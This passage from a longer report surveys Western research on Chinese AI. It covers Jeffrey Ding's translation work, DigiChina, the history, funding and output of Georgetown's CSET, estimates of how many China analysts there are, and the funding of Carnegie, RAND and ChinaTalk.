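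After a year of translating, Ding published five findings. The first concerned language. Chinese outlets translated and analysed important Western AI news within a day or two, but English readers got very little in return. (Even the AIDP, the most important Chinese AI document of its time, had taken four specialists twelve days.)

Ding's second and best-known finding was that Western observers consistently overrated Chinese AI. He blamed sensational journalism, interest groups and ignorance of Chinese companies' technical work. One of his two main sources was an essay by Li Guofei, a writer respected among Chinese investors, who had interviewed Tencent insiders. Li reported that Tencent's algorithms still produced "a very imprecise profile of users", because departments kept customer data to themselves. The team behind the advertising algorithms for WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, could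 not use the WeChat team's data. Li also wrote that "pitifully few" engineers worked solely on improving algorithms. Ding's other main source was an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, whose author argued that only Baidu and Huawei were "really doing AI". Few Chinese companies were making the chips and software frameworks that AI depends on.

Two articles cannot settle how good a country's AI is. Li's essay was about one company, and clumsy advertising algorithms reveal little about a research laboratory. Ding also chose what to translate, usually something he had enjoyed reading that week, and a sceptical insider's account is more enjoyable than a press release. But he also had broader evidence from his 2018 Oxford report, in which an index built from data, hardware, research and talent, and the commercial AI sector put China's capabilities at about half the American level. Other Chinese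 writers were gloomy as well. Schneider's *A Chinese 'AI Winter' on the Horizon?*, which appeared in a DigiChina report and in his newsletter ChinaTalk, presented an anonymous Chinese investor's worries about scarce data and the difficulty of selling AI to businesses.

Ding's other findings complicated the idea of a race between two countries. He wrote that Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing did important work for Microsoft but had also trained more than 4,800 Chinese interns, over 500 of whom had gone on to work at large Chinese technology companies. He noted that the Chinese state wanted AI for public security, and that the facial-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii were involved in its campaign in Xinjiang. He also rejected the claim that Chinese people don't care about privacy, citing a Chinese research centre that had assessed the privacy policies of 1,550 websites and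 apps.

### How the 2019 judgement has aged

Ding was probably right that people overestimated China's capabilities in 2018, but he was still calling this a consistent misconception in a 2023 interview with Asterisk, where he said it happened again with every new Chinese language model. In December 2024 and January 2025, DeepSeek released models that cast doubt on this view.

By December 2025, Webster and his co-authors at Stanford HAI and DigiChina thought that Chinese models seemed to have "caught up or even pulled ahead". That was too generous if they meant the best models of any kind. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3 with its scores on 35 benchmarks. The blogger scaling01 (2026) counted the results in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and found that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Moonshot had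 chosen the tests, so the real gap may have been wider. Even so, a Chinese model that anyone could download was competing with the best American ones, and a reader who still relied on Ding's 2019 finding would have badly underrated it.

Ding had changed his argument by about 2024, when he wrote the essay *China's AI Implementation Gap*. In it, he accepted that some Chinese models now scored higher on certain benchmarks than their strongest Western rivals, but argued that this mattered less than how widely an economy uses AI. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and such technologies raise productivity only after many industries have adopted them and reorganised their work around them. In his account, the United States rose between 1870 and 1914 mainly by spreading machine tools across almost every branch of industry, rather than by dominating the most important inventions.

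On that measure, Ding thought China was well behind. The country ranked 83rd on an index of access to information technology and its use, 67 places below the United States. American firms' cloud adoption rate in 2018 was over 85%, more than double the Chinese rate. Fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized companies had started projects to run their business on data-based predictions, according to a 2020 report. These figures weaken the essay because they are older than the language models whose spread he wanted to predict.

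More recent figures count against Ding's argument. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports more than 100 million daily users for ByteDance's Doubao chatbot and over 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. Ding could reply that chatting with Doubao does not make a factory more productive and that many downloaded models are never put to serious use. His example of useful AI was a system that spots defects in newly made knives. Comparable figures on how Chinese and American businesses use AI would test his argument much better than download counts.

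Ding has not joined the opposite camp. In spring 2026, he linked in *ChinAI Newsletter* to Chinese articles with titles such as "Don't Overestimate Nvidia; Don't Underestimate DeepSeek". In May he published *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* there, and the word "dogma" leaves little doubt that he is critical of the company's position.

### What a few part-time translators could cover

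DigiChina was very cheap. The $250,000 from the Harvard and MIT fund works out at about $3,000 for each of the 80 or so items DigiChina had published by 2020. Ford's first grant came to $175,000 a year, less than a quarter of one per cent of the annual sum in the two congressional translation bills. The Ford Foundation (2022) gave a similar annual amount, $600,000 over three years, to Interpret: China, a translation platform at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

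These sums leave out most of the cost. Universities, a consultancy and think tanks paid the salaries of people who translated on the side and had already spent years learning Chinese and studying Chinese politics. Ding's newsletter began as a by-product of an internship. A funder would need much more money to repeat the experiment with people who had no other income.

The volunteers supplied the most important material on AI policy. In 2018 an English reader could study the national plan, the industry ministry's follow-up and several competing explanations of both. But a weekly newsletter can present only about fifty main texts a year, a tiny fraction of what FBIS used to publish. Local governments got little attention, although Ding himself said that they and the provinces account for more than half of China's public spending on science and technology. DigiChina concentrated on laws, regulations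 and official plans, so it was of limited help in learning how Chinese laboratories trained their models or what the armed forces bought.

The translators were also under no obligation to continue. In 2020, Webster hoped to build a searchable database of Chinese originals and English translations, with background entries on institutions and legal phrases, but he did not yet have the money for more staff. Officials who needed a particular provincial notice translated by a deadline still had to find someone in government to do it or go without a translation.

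## The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2019 to 2026

Unlike DigiChina, whose founders had the skills before they looked for money, CSET started with the money. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch it. Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, confirms the sum, which some secondary accounts wrongly give as $15 million. The grant averaged $11 million a year, about sixty times what the Ford Foundation later gave DigiChina.

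The centre had two employees in December 2018 and 53 full-time staff about three years later. In *CSET*, a 2022 ChinaTalk interview with the centre's director, Schneider called the centre the closest thing America had to an "open-source China research headquarters".

### What the funder wanted

Open Philanthropy expected governments to intervene more in AI as the technology advanced. It thought their spending decisions and regulations could do great good or great harm, depending on details nobody could yet foresee, and it wanted officials to have good advice by the time they made those decisions. It also thought national-security officials cared too much about staying ahead, a view it took from *Technology Roulette*, a report by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. Danzig argued that a technological lead does not prevent accidents, and that a single-minded pursuit of one could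 make accidents and arms races more likely.

China hardly figures in this reasoning. The funder's page mentions the country only in the biographies of the founding staff. CSET's stated goals did not name China, but they included assessing technology in "countries of interest to U.S. policy communities", which in practice mostly meant China. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), Toner, one of the centre's founders and now its director, recalled that when she started working on the subject around 2017, people in AI kept giving her reasons why AI was not a race with China. She said she had to explain that the national-security agencies were already organising themselves around competition with China, and that AI was only a small part of that competition.

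Schneider, who was interviewing her, had a theory that CSET existed only because of its first director, Jason Matheny. Schneider said he himself had spent years trying and failing to persuade funders that competition with China mattered, and that it took someone they trusted to persuade them. Open Philanthropy's account partly supports this theory. Open Philanthropy wrote that Matheny's leadership contributed substantially to the case for the grant and that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. Other risks it listed were that too little was known about advanced AI for anyone to give useful advice, and that a prominent think tank might draw regulators to the subject too early.

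Matheny left for a White House post in February 2021, but Open Philanthropy kept funding CSET. It had given another $8 million that January, and in August it added $38.92 million over three years for general support, bringing its three awards to $101.92 million. CSET announced the August award as an increase of $42 million and put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. It did not explain why its figure for the August award was about $3 million higher than Open Philanthropy's. Dewey Murdick, Matheny's successor, told the university's student newspaper that the first grant was "basically a risk" and the new one a "validation" (The Hoya's *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*).

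Murdick told Schneider that Open Philanthropy had no editorial control and did not review his hires. Schneider replied that having a single funder still makes a difference.

### Intelligence veterans, linguists and data scientists

Several founders came from government research and intelligence. Matheny had directed IARPA, the research organisation of the US intelligence agencies, and Murdick had managed programmes there. Toner had advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI at Open Philanthropy itself, then spent nine months in Beijing studying Mandarin and the Chinese AI industry as an affiliate of the Oxford centre where Jeffrey Ding had been an intern.

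William Hannas links CSET to FBIS, the older government translation service. He monitored Asian-language publications for FBIS while teaching Chinese and Korean at Georgetown, and later became the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at its successor, the Open Source Enterprise. He was one of the CIA's most experienced readers of Chinese technical material, and at CSET he could publish under his own name.

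Hannas and his colleague Huey-Meei Chang, a specialist in Chinese science and technology, drew on this experience in *The Diplomat* after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Western observers in early 2025. They argued that people had begun to take Chinese AI seriously but wrongly assumed that large statistical models were China's only route to human-level AI. They said Chinese researchers were seriously pursuing several other approaches. Testing DeepSeek's models would reveal nothing about those approaches.

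The data team, which had nine members in 2022, is larger than the group of China specialists. In July 2026, CSET's *Our Team* page listed 56 people, or 49 without the non-resident fellows and affiliates. About a dozen of the 49 had jobs such as data scientist, software engineer or survey researcher. By title or job description, only Hannas, Chang and the translation manager, Ben Murphy, worked mainly on Chinese material. Others also study China, and Toner says China specialists are spread throughout the organisation, but CSET does not publish how many of its staff read Chinese. Most of the remaining staff work on subjects such as cybersecurity, biotechnology, the American workforce and the US armed forces.

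### Output and cost

CSET published detailed figures for its first three years and for 2023, but few since. The table combines its annual reports with the July 2026 staff list.

| Period | Full-time staff | Reports and other analysis | Translations | Briefings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2022, in total | 53 | 165 reports | 357 | 200 by May 2020 |
| 2022 | No figure (21 people joined) | No figure | No figure | "Dozens" of policymakers on one subject |
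| 2023 | 63 | Over 50 reports and over 50 blog posts and commentaries | Over 25 | Over 300 |
| 2024 | No figure | Over 80 pieces | "Dozens" | "Hundreds" |
| 2025 | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| July 2026 | 49 | No figure | No figure | No figure |

The centre's staff seems to have shrunk by about a fifth between 2023 and 2026, although a count from a web page may differ from one that uses the centre's definition of full-time. Output probably also dipped in 2024, if the 80 pieces include blog posts.

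The translation figures are harder to compare. CSET (2023) put its total since founding at 510 translations by the end of 2023, of which 192 were public. That works out at about 77 new translations a year in 2022 and 2023, down from nearly 120 a year before 2022. The "over 25" for 2023 is so much lower that it probably includes only the translations CSET published.

Spread over the seven years from 2019 to 2025, Open Philanthropy's three awards come to about $14.6 million a year. With between 53 and 63 staff, that is roughly $230,000 to $275,000 per person per year. The money also had to pay for datasets, translators and student assistants, of whom CSET had employed 78 by early 2022, so this is not a salary figure. The cost per person was higher in the first two years, when the staff was still small. The estimate leaves out other donors, such as the Hewlett Foundation, which committed $5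 million over five years to the centre's work on AI and cybersecurity. But CSET also passed some of its money on, through a programme that made several million dollars' worth of grants for technical research elsewhere. Toner ran that programme before she became director.

Schneider, who has written think-tank reports for a living, guessed that some CSET reports cost more than $750,000, when $100,000 to $200,000 is common. Only a few can have cost that much, because even if Open Philanthropy's money had paid only for the 50 or so reports of 2023, the average cost would have been less than $300,000.

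### From a question to a briefing

CSET's early work on computer chips is the best example of what unrestricted funding allowed. Saif Khan, a former technology lawyer, joined in 2019 and asked where China could be slowed down if it and the United States were competing over AI. He settled on the machines that make chips, above all the photolithography equipment that prints circuits onto silicon, because the companies able to build the most advanced ones were all in democratic countries. Murdick said that lithography normally made policymakers' eyes roll back in their heads, but he gave Khan several years to study it, which few funders of short projects would have done for a subject that officials had not yet asked about. By early 2022 the centre had published more than ten analyses of the chip supply chain.

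CSET's analysts can order translations of foreign sources, and officials and other outsiders can request them too. *CSET at Three*, a report on the center's first three years, calls foreign languages a kind of "soft encryption" that hides public documents from American analysts. CSET has translated China's 14th Five-Year Plan and a series of Chinese articles about 35 "stranglehold" technologies that the country could not make for itself. Each translation comes with a short summary, a description of the source and notes on terminology.

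CSET could publish only 118 of its first 357 translations because copyright covered the rest. Copyright had also limited what FBIS could sell. By the end of 2023, CSET had still made less than two-fifths of its translations public. It welcomed the 2021 bill for a government translation centre as a vindication of its approach and offered to work alongside such a centre.

Translation works best for a few important documents. To follow a whole field of research, the data team combines scientific articles from six large collections in several languages and removes the duplicates. It matches different names for the same institution, so that papers from "Google London" and "DeepMind" both count as Google's. A classifier then picks out the papers about AI. By 2022 the combined collection held about 240 million articles, around 90% of them in Chinese or English.

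The team's best-known product, the Map of Science, groups these articles by which ones cite each other. Papers linked by citations usually deal with the same problem, even if they use different words for it, so the map finds related work that a keyword search would miss. Murdick said the first pass produced about 240,000 clusters, which the team cut to the 126,000 or so that were still active. Users can look for clusters that are growing fast, have military funding or have many authors from companies. CSET put the map online in October 2021. Murdick thought no company would have built it, since too few people would pay for it.

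Many of the centre's studies combine translated documents, data and investigation. In 2019 its analysts investigated a claim circulating in Washington that China spent $70 billion a year on AI research and development. They could not establish the exact amount but concluded that the claim was probably about ten times too high. Mark Lewis, a former senior Pentagon research official, recalled people in meetings there saying that "according to CSET China is not 10 feet tall". CSET printed his remark in its own publicity, but the finding is good evidence that the centre did not just give officials reasons for alarm.

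The last part of the model is to take the results to officials. Toner said that from the beginning her colleagues had sought out the relevant policymakers, briefed them and worked with their staff on legislation. Officials also find public research easy to use because they can send colleagues a link, whereas internal government reports are often classified and hard to share.

It is difficult to say how much such briefings change. CSET claims that its chip research contributed to the CHIPS for America Act and helped several administrations think about controls on chipmaking equipment, but many other people were lobbying on the same subject. The movement of staff into government is easier to trace. Khan went on secondment to the National Security Council, and by early 2022, 19 former staff and students had gone into public service. In 2022 another four researchers began one-year fellowships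 in the government.

### Reading nearly 3,000 military contracts

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, which CSET published in September 2025, best shows what a large team can do. "Military-civil fusion" is the Chinese policy of using civilian companies and universities to strengthen the armed forces. Western officials had argued for years about how far it had gone, often based on speeches and plans, while CSET's researchers looked at who was winning the army's contracts.

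*Harnessed Lightning*, a smaller study of the same kind by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, was published in 2021. It examined about 350 AI contracts from among 66,000 purchasing records that the Chinese military released between April and November 2020. The 2025 study covered nearly 3,000 contract awards related to AI.

The team used language models to extract the details from the documents. Toner said a larger group could check the results and compare several models to learn when a job needed an expensive one and when a faster, cheaper one would do. Checking is important in this kind of study because a model that confuses the buyer with the supplier, or treats one company under two names as two companies, will distort any count of who sells to the army.

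The researchers found that the biggest contracts went to state-owned enterprises, the army's traditional suppliers, but that most contracts went to what CSET called "non-traditional" vendors, meaning private companies and universities. The study does not show that private companies now dominate Chinese military AI, because a supplier can win many contracts and still receive little of the money.

Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick, two of the centre's researchers, wrote in *Foreign Policy* that the data left "little doubt" that military-civil fusion had become a reality. The contracts do show that civilian suppliers sell AI to the army. They are much weaker evidence of whether the equipment works or whether soldiers use it, and public records presumably omit the most secret purchases. In 2024 Bresnick had himself described serious technical obstacles to China's military use of AI, and both findings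 may be right. CSET (2026) went further in its annual report and said it was using the contracts to work out what China would do "before they do it". The centre has begun a second series on requests for bids, which show what a buyer wants, but armies often ask for things they never get.

The *Wall Street Journal* ran an exclusive story on the study, and in October CSET held a conference on it, with John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, as the main speaker. CSET says the work also informed congressional oversight of chip exports to China.

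One person almost certainly could not have done this work in 2019. By 2025 Schneider could make data visualisations in two hours that he had once assumed needed a team and a budget like CSET's, and a researcher could have used a language model to extract data from 3,000 documents. That researcher would still have had a great deal of work to do collecting the records, checking the extractions against the Chinese text and maintaining the dataset for later studies.

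Georgetown was slow to give its researchers the protection from lawsuits that a large institution should be able to provide. Anna Puglisi, a former senior fellow, told the House select committee in September 2024 that the Chinese genetics company BGI had threatened to sue her for libel over a report she wrote at CSET. The university had at first refused to cover her legal costs, according to the *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. After she testified, Georgetown said that it stood fully behind the report and would defend the authors in court.

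### A new director, more competitors and different donors

Toner took over from Murdick on 2 September 2025, as CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025) announced. Cara LaPointe, previously director of strategic assessment at the Department of the Navy, joined that autumn as director of analysis. In October the centre set up a six-member advisory board that included Alan Estevez, a former under secretary of commerce. CSET still described Toner as interim director when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April 2026, but by July its staff page had dropped "interim" from her title.

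Toner told ChinaTalk that the founders had aimed, among other things, to show other think tanks a different way of working, and that they had succeeded. She pointed to RAND's large new programme on technology and national security, and to the translations and data visualisations of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the think tank behind Interpret: China. CSET was early, but DigiChina was publishing translations before it existed, and demand for research on Chinese technology grew so much in those years that other think tanks might have expanded without CSET's example. Toner accepted that the imitators were now competitors. She wanted to rely more on what they found hardest to copy, and gave the centre's expertise on China as the best example.

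Toner was less sure how to reach people. Schneider complained that shouting matches on social media had become part of the real debate on AI policy, and that so much money now depended on the research that some participants argued in bad faith. Toner thought this description left out the many government specialists who still wanted details and evidence, but she agreed that readers increasingly follow individuals rather than institutions. Some of her colleagues were happy to try building a following, while those who had worked in intelligence dreaded the idea.

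Toner also wanted CSET to do more on the most advanced AI systems. Open Philanthropy had founded the centre largely because it worried about where AI might lead. More than six years later, Toner said that although she came from the AI safety community, most of her team were not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AI as capable as humans was close. She was hiring someone to study frontier AI, and in July 2025 the centre had held a workshop on whether AI could take over AI research, where experts disagreed strongly. Toner said that CSET has no house view and that its researchers can disagree even on the most contentious subjects.

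CSET's donors have changed more than its research. In 2022 Murdick said that CSET took no money from governments or companies, so that nobody could pay it to answer a particular question. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists Microsoft, Google Research and the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, among the centre's donors. In 2025 Google's charitable arm gave $1 million or more, Apple and the defence contractor Leidos each gave between $15,000 and $99,999, and Nvidia gave less than $15,000. Nvidia's gift was small, but CSET's researchers study the export of its chips to China. Companies can also join a new membership programme, the CSET Forum, to support the centre and have more contact with its experts.

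Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving, is not on the 2025 list under either name. It may still be funding CSET, because the list covers only gifts made that year and CSET had expected the 2021 grant to last through 2025. But the named donors together gave at least $2.4 million, and at most about $6.4 million unless one of the two largest gifts was well above $1 million. Both figures are far below the $14.6 million a year that Open Philanthropy's awards had averaged. It is unclear whether Coefficient Giving has made another large grant since.

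## How many analysts there are and who pays them, 2022 to 2026

CSET's staff of 50 to 60 was very large for such a small field. In 2022 Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, and Pradyumna Prasad, a young blogger, estimated that only about 700 people outside the US government researched any aspect of China for a living, and that about five of them specialised in Chinese semiconductor policy. No more careful count seems to have been published since.

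### The 2022 headcount

Schneider and Prasad published their estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. They wanted philanthropists to pay for research on China because they thought it could make a war between China and the United States less likely. A small headcount helped their case, but they warned that some of the figures could be wrong by a factor of two and proposed a proper survey of the field, costing perhaps $1 million.

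Schneider estimated the count from his knowledge of the field, not from staff lists. He had interviewed more than 250 journalists, academics and policymakers for his podcast and had spent six years in think tanks, and he guessed how many China researchers each type of employer had. For academics, he started from a National Committee on US-China Relations programme that trains twenty scholars every two years to make their work more useful to policymakers, which comes to about 150 people over 15 years. He put the number of academics whose work touches on China policy at 250, without explaining the increase.

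| Group | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| Senior fellows at the most influential Washington think tanks | 15 |
| Research assistants there with at least passable Mandarin | 24 |
| Researchers at FFRDCs and similar bodies, such as RAND | 50 |
| Researchers at American military universities | 100 |
| American academics whose work touches on China policy | 250 |
| Sum of these groups | 439 |
| Schneider and Prasad's total | About 700 |

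The gap of about 260 seems to consist of academics in other countries whose research reaches Washington, so the American total was probably nearer 450 than 700. The post's summary, however, placed all 700 in the United States. The post also gave two figures for China researchers at the military universities, two dozen in one paragraph and a hundred in another. The government runs those universities, so their staff are only loosely outside it. Another hundred or so Americans worked on China for political-risk firms, trade associations and companies' lobbying offices. Schneider counted them separately because their work mostly served their employers. With them included, the American total was probably about 550.

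At Schneider's assumed average salary of $100,000, 700 people would cost $70 million a year, or between $35 million and $140 million if the headcount is off by a factor of two. Researchers also need offices, travel, data and sometimes translators. At the $230,000 or more per person that Open Philanthropy's funding provided at CSET, 700 researchers would cost over $160 million. That estimate is still too simple, because universities pay many of the academics largely to teach.

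By subject, Schneider could think of perhaps three people working on Chinese biotechnology, five on space, five on semiconductor policy, a dozen on decision-making at the top of the party and 20 on the armed forces. He did not list AI, although he and Prasad proposed counting the analysts who could study AI safety in China and commissioning research on the Chinese debate about it. In October 2022 the US government imposed sweeping controls on exports of advanced chips to China. If Schneider was right, perhaps five outside specialists could assess the policy.

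In mid-2023 he gave his estimate without a margin of error. In a grant application on Manifund, a website where donors discuss proposals in public, he wrote that there were "no more than 700 China researchers" in the United States (ChinaTalk's *Support for deep coverage of China and AI*). Joel Becker, one of the donors, repeated the figure and called this level of neglect "almost unbelievable", but still listed it among his reasons for supporting the project.

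Schneider's later figures are much smaller because they cover a narrower group, so they don't show that the field had shrunk since 2022. At the start of 2025, ChinaTalk said that "maybe three people" were writing full time in English about China's AI industry. That December, he wrote in ChinaTalk's *Our Year in Review* (2025) that there were still only a handful of analysts working publicly in English on technology and China. Both figures look too low, unless he meant to exclude people who divide their time between industry, regulation and military affairs, as many at CSET and Carnegie do. Schneider was again looking for money both times.

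None of these figures includes intelligence analysts, whose number is secret. Former officials told Schneider that the agencies' demand for work on China had grown faster than their ability to hire and train people for it. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA analyst, said on ChinaTalk that the agencies filled the gaps with specialists in other regions, such as the Middle East, so a count of the government's China analysts would overstate how many know China well. Several people who had left the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency also told Schneider that they could do deep, long-term research only once they were outside.

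### Open Philanthropy's grants to Carnegie and RAND

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment is one of the better-known specialists in Chinese AI policy. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, he examined how face-swapping apps, investigative journalists and companies' own arguments shaped China's rules. Open Philanthropy gave Carnegie $597,717 in March 2022 for two years of research led by Sheehan. A second two-year grant of $443,732 followed in April 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)*. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was Open Philanthropy's main funder.

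The two grants come to about $299,000 and $222,000 a year, each enough to pay a senior researcher and one or two juniors. If the first began soon after the award, it ran out about a year before the second arrived. Carnegie has other donors and may have covered the gap, but a researcher without such an institution would have had to find another job.

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $32 million in six gifts between April 2023 and May 2025, about thirty times what it gave for Sheehan's work. The largest, $10.5 million, is listed in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. All six were to be spent at the discretion of Jason Matheny, who had become RAND's president after running CSET and working in the White House. As with CSET, the funder was relying largely on its confidence in one man. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*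 explains that Open Philanthropy had been impressed with his work in those posts.

| Award date | Recipient | Amount | Stated use | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Carnegie | $597,717 | Research on international AI governance | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Training, a research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new China research centre | Open Philanthropy |
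| April 2024 | RAND | $2.5 million | Training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| 2024, probably July | RAND | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2024 | RAND | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Good Ventures |
| April 2025 | Carnegie | $443,732 | Research on international AI governance and frontier AI companies | Good Ventures |
| May 2025 | RAND | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 | Good Ventures |

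These descriptions don't show how much RAND spent on China. The new China centre was one of four uses for the gifts of October 2023 and May 2025, totalling $13 million, and may also have received part of the $5 million. RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center also received $1 million in 2025 from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*.

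Even the stated purpose of Sheehan's grants does not mention China. Open Philanthropy filed them, like the gifts to RAND, under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". The same budget funded a three-year grant of $4.8 million to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (Open Philanthropy, *Center for a New American Security work on AI governance*). Much of the philanthropic money for research on Chinese AI is therefore given for work on AI governance, and some of the people it pays study China. This makes the field's income hard to total. It also means that China researchers could lose their funding because a donor changed its mind about AI.

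Coefficient Giving's budget is growing for now. The funder increased its total giving by more than half in 2025 and directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Most of that money is for work unrelated to China or AI.

### Governments, companies and older foundations

The US government pays for a large part of the field. Schneider counted 439 researchers in his American groups, about a third of them at military universities and bodies such as RAND. Schneider says that Norway, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan also each gave millions of dollars a year for research in Washington in the hope of influencing US policy, but mostly in one-year grants of less than $250,000.

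In 2022, most corporate lobbying departments planned for a year at most and spent under $250,000 on each project. Foundations such as Ford and Smith Richardson also tended to make small, short grants. Schneider looked through the donor lists of the main think tanks and found only two defence contractors, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, that consistently gave more than $500,000 a year. He did not expect any of these donors to pay for a lasting expansion.

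Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, has supported both new and established producers of this analysis. At the start of 2025, ChinaTalk named his philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Futures, among its donors but did not give the amount. Schmidt also founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technological competition with China. According to Schneider, its newsletter had 35,000 subscribers in December 2025 and was the second-largest think tank newsletter on Substack, after ChinaTalk.

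### ChinaTalk and the newsletter business

Few people will pay for analysis of China, which makes it hard for a newsletter to rely on paying readers instead of donors. In 2022 Schneider thought that only one independent newsletter on the subject, Bill Bishop's *Sinocism*, earned enough to support a full-time job. Many of the most likely customers were officials, who had to pay with their own money.

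The China Project, a news company with reporters and a paid data service, closed in November 2023 after a promised source of funding fell through. Its editor, Jeremy Goldkorn, wrote that subscriptions were growing steadily but could not yet sustain the business (ThePrint). People in the United States and China had accused the company of working for the other country's government. Goldkorn said that its legal costs were "enormous" and that the accusations had made it hard to attract investors, sponsors and advertisers (The Independent, *The China Project*), though a think tank would not have needed advertisers.

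ChinaTalk began as a student project at Peking University, and Schneider ran it alongside a job until 2023. At that point it had 26,000 subscribers and a budget of about $35,000 a year, all from subscriptions and the occasional advert. Irene Zhang, its "chief China AI correspondent", worked for it about five hours a week. It paid outside contributors $100 an article, so Schneider could not ask much of them.

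In his Manifund application that summer, Schneider asked for $150,000 so that he could give up corporate consulting and spend $85,000 on a researcher to write about China and AI safety for a year. Becker offered $10,000 and later another $5,000. After speaking to Schneider, he concluded that philanthropists avoided China because they knew little about it and feared the politics, and that advertisers were nervous for similar reasons. Effective altruists also worried that work on Chinese AI might encourage a race. Becker learned that Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, admired ChinaTalk but was too busy to consider such small grants. A large funder with a small staff may find large grants easier to make than small ones, and a few months later Muehlhauser recommended the $10.5 million for RAND.

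ChinaTalk eventually received funding, and by the start of 2025 it had hired its first two full-time employees and hoped to have at least five by the middle of the year. Its donors then included Emergent Ventures, a grant programme founded by the economist Tyler Cowen, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. At the end of 2025 Schneider named four analysts who had joined him. The current team consists of Schneider and four others, including Irene Zhang.

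ChinaTalk's audience has grown much faster than its staff. It reported 50,000 subscribers in early 2025 and 65,000 at the end of the year, and passed 75,000 in mid-2026, according to *The 20 Most Interesting Ideas We've Found in 2026* (ChinaTalk, 2026). Schneider described the growth in 2025 as 60%, which implies about 41,000 subscribers at the start of the year, so he may have counted differently. Most subscribers read for free. In 2025 the team published more than 150 newsletters and about a hundred podcasts.

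Some of this output is original research. In 2026 two of the analysts, Aqib Zakaria and Nick Corvino, estimated how much computing power China has for AI. Zakaria added up chip shipments, domestic production, reported smuggling and computing power rented from Western cloud companies. Corvino worked backwards from demand. Both arrived at the equivalent of about 2.7 or 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly an eighth of the world total. They were colleagues on a small team, and Corvino's article came out a day after Zakaria's, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked at separate organisations.

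Schneider accepts only unrestricted funding. He argues that donors who pay for projects expect long reports and small events, and that Chinese AI moves so fast that a long report is often out of date before it is finished. Researchers at traditional think tanks who want to record a podcast or write a quick newsletter tend to do it in their own time, because no grant covers it. Schneider admitted that his rule had limited hiring, since fewer donors will give money on those terms. In at least one exception, Tarbell, an organisation that supports journalism about AI, gave a grant for an article on AI in Chinese schools by Lily Ottinger, ChinaTalk's managing editor.

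ChinaTalk refuses restricted grants but still takes money from companies. The newsletter's information page lists past grants from Coefficient Giving, Anthropic, the Andrew Marshall Foundation and others. Its corporate sponsors have included the AI companies Cognition and ElevenLabs and the government contractor Accenture Federal Services. Schneider has hired someone to find partners, and he now offers sponsored articles and paid interviews. He tells advertisers that readers in the White House, Congress and federal agencies "quite literally write the policies" on China. Anthropic's funding is awkward because the newsletter has reported on how Chinese developers evade the company's ban on using its models in China.

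Smaller newsletters cost much less. The Ford Foundation is giving the translation newsletter Sinification $352,648 for the three years to July 2028 (Ford Foundation, *Sinification*). That is about $118,000 a year, or roughly one salary. *Recode China AI* has one named author, Tony Peng. He explained in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026) that an AI agent drafts most of his weekly digest and that he then checks and edits it. In a quiet holiday week in October 2026, he was tracking 132 stories, 68 of them in Chinese.

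### Carnegie's China AI Initiative and Concordia AI

Sheehan now runs Carnegie's China AI Initiative with Scott Singer, who also organises unofficial talks between American and Chinese AI experts. The group studies AI governance, robotics and relations between the two countries. Its paper *Embodied AI* is about China's belief that leadership in AI will depend on robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Carnegie also wants the initiative to "build the wider community of analysts", which few think tanks try to do.

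The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace lists ten people on the team, but they amount to far fewer than ten full-time jobs. One is a senior vice president who also directs the Europe programme, and another helps to run the whole technology programme. Two are visiting researchers and two are non-resident scholars. One of the visiting researchers, Nick Corvino, was a ChinaTalk analyst in 2025. Zilan Qian, a non-resident scholar, has also written for ChinaTalk and is a research scholar at GovAI, the successor to the Oxford centre where Jeffrey Ding started. Adding up the staff listed by these organisations would count some people two or three times.

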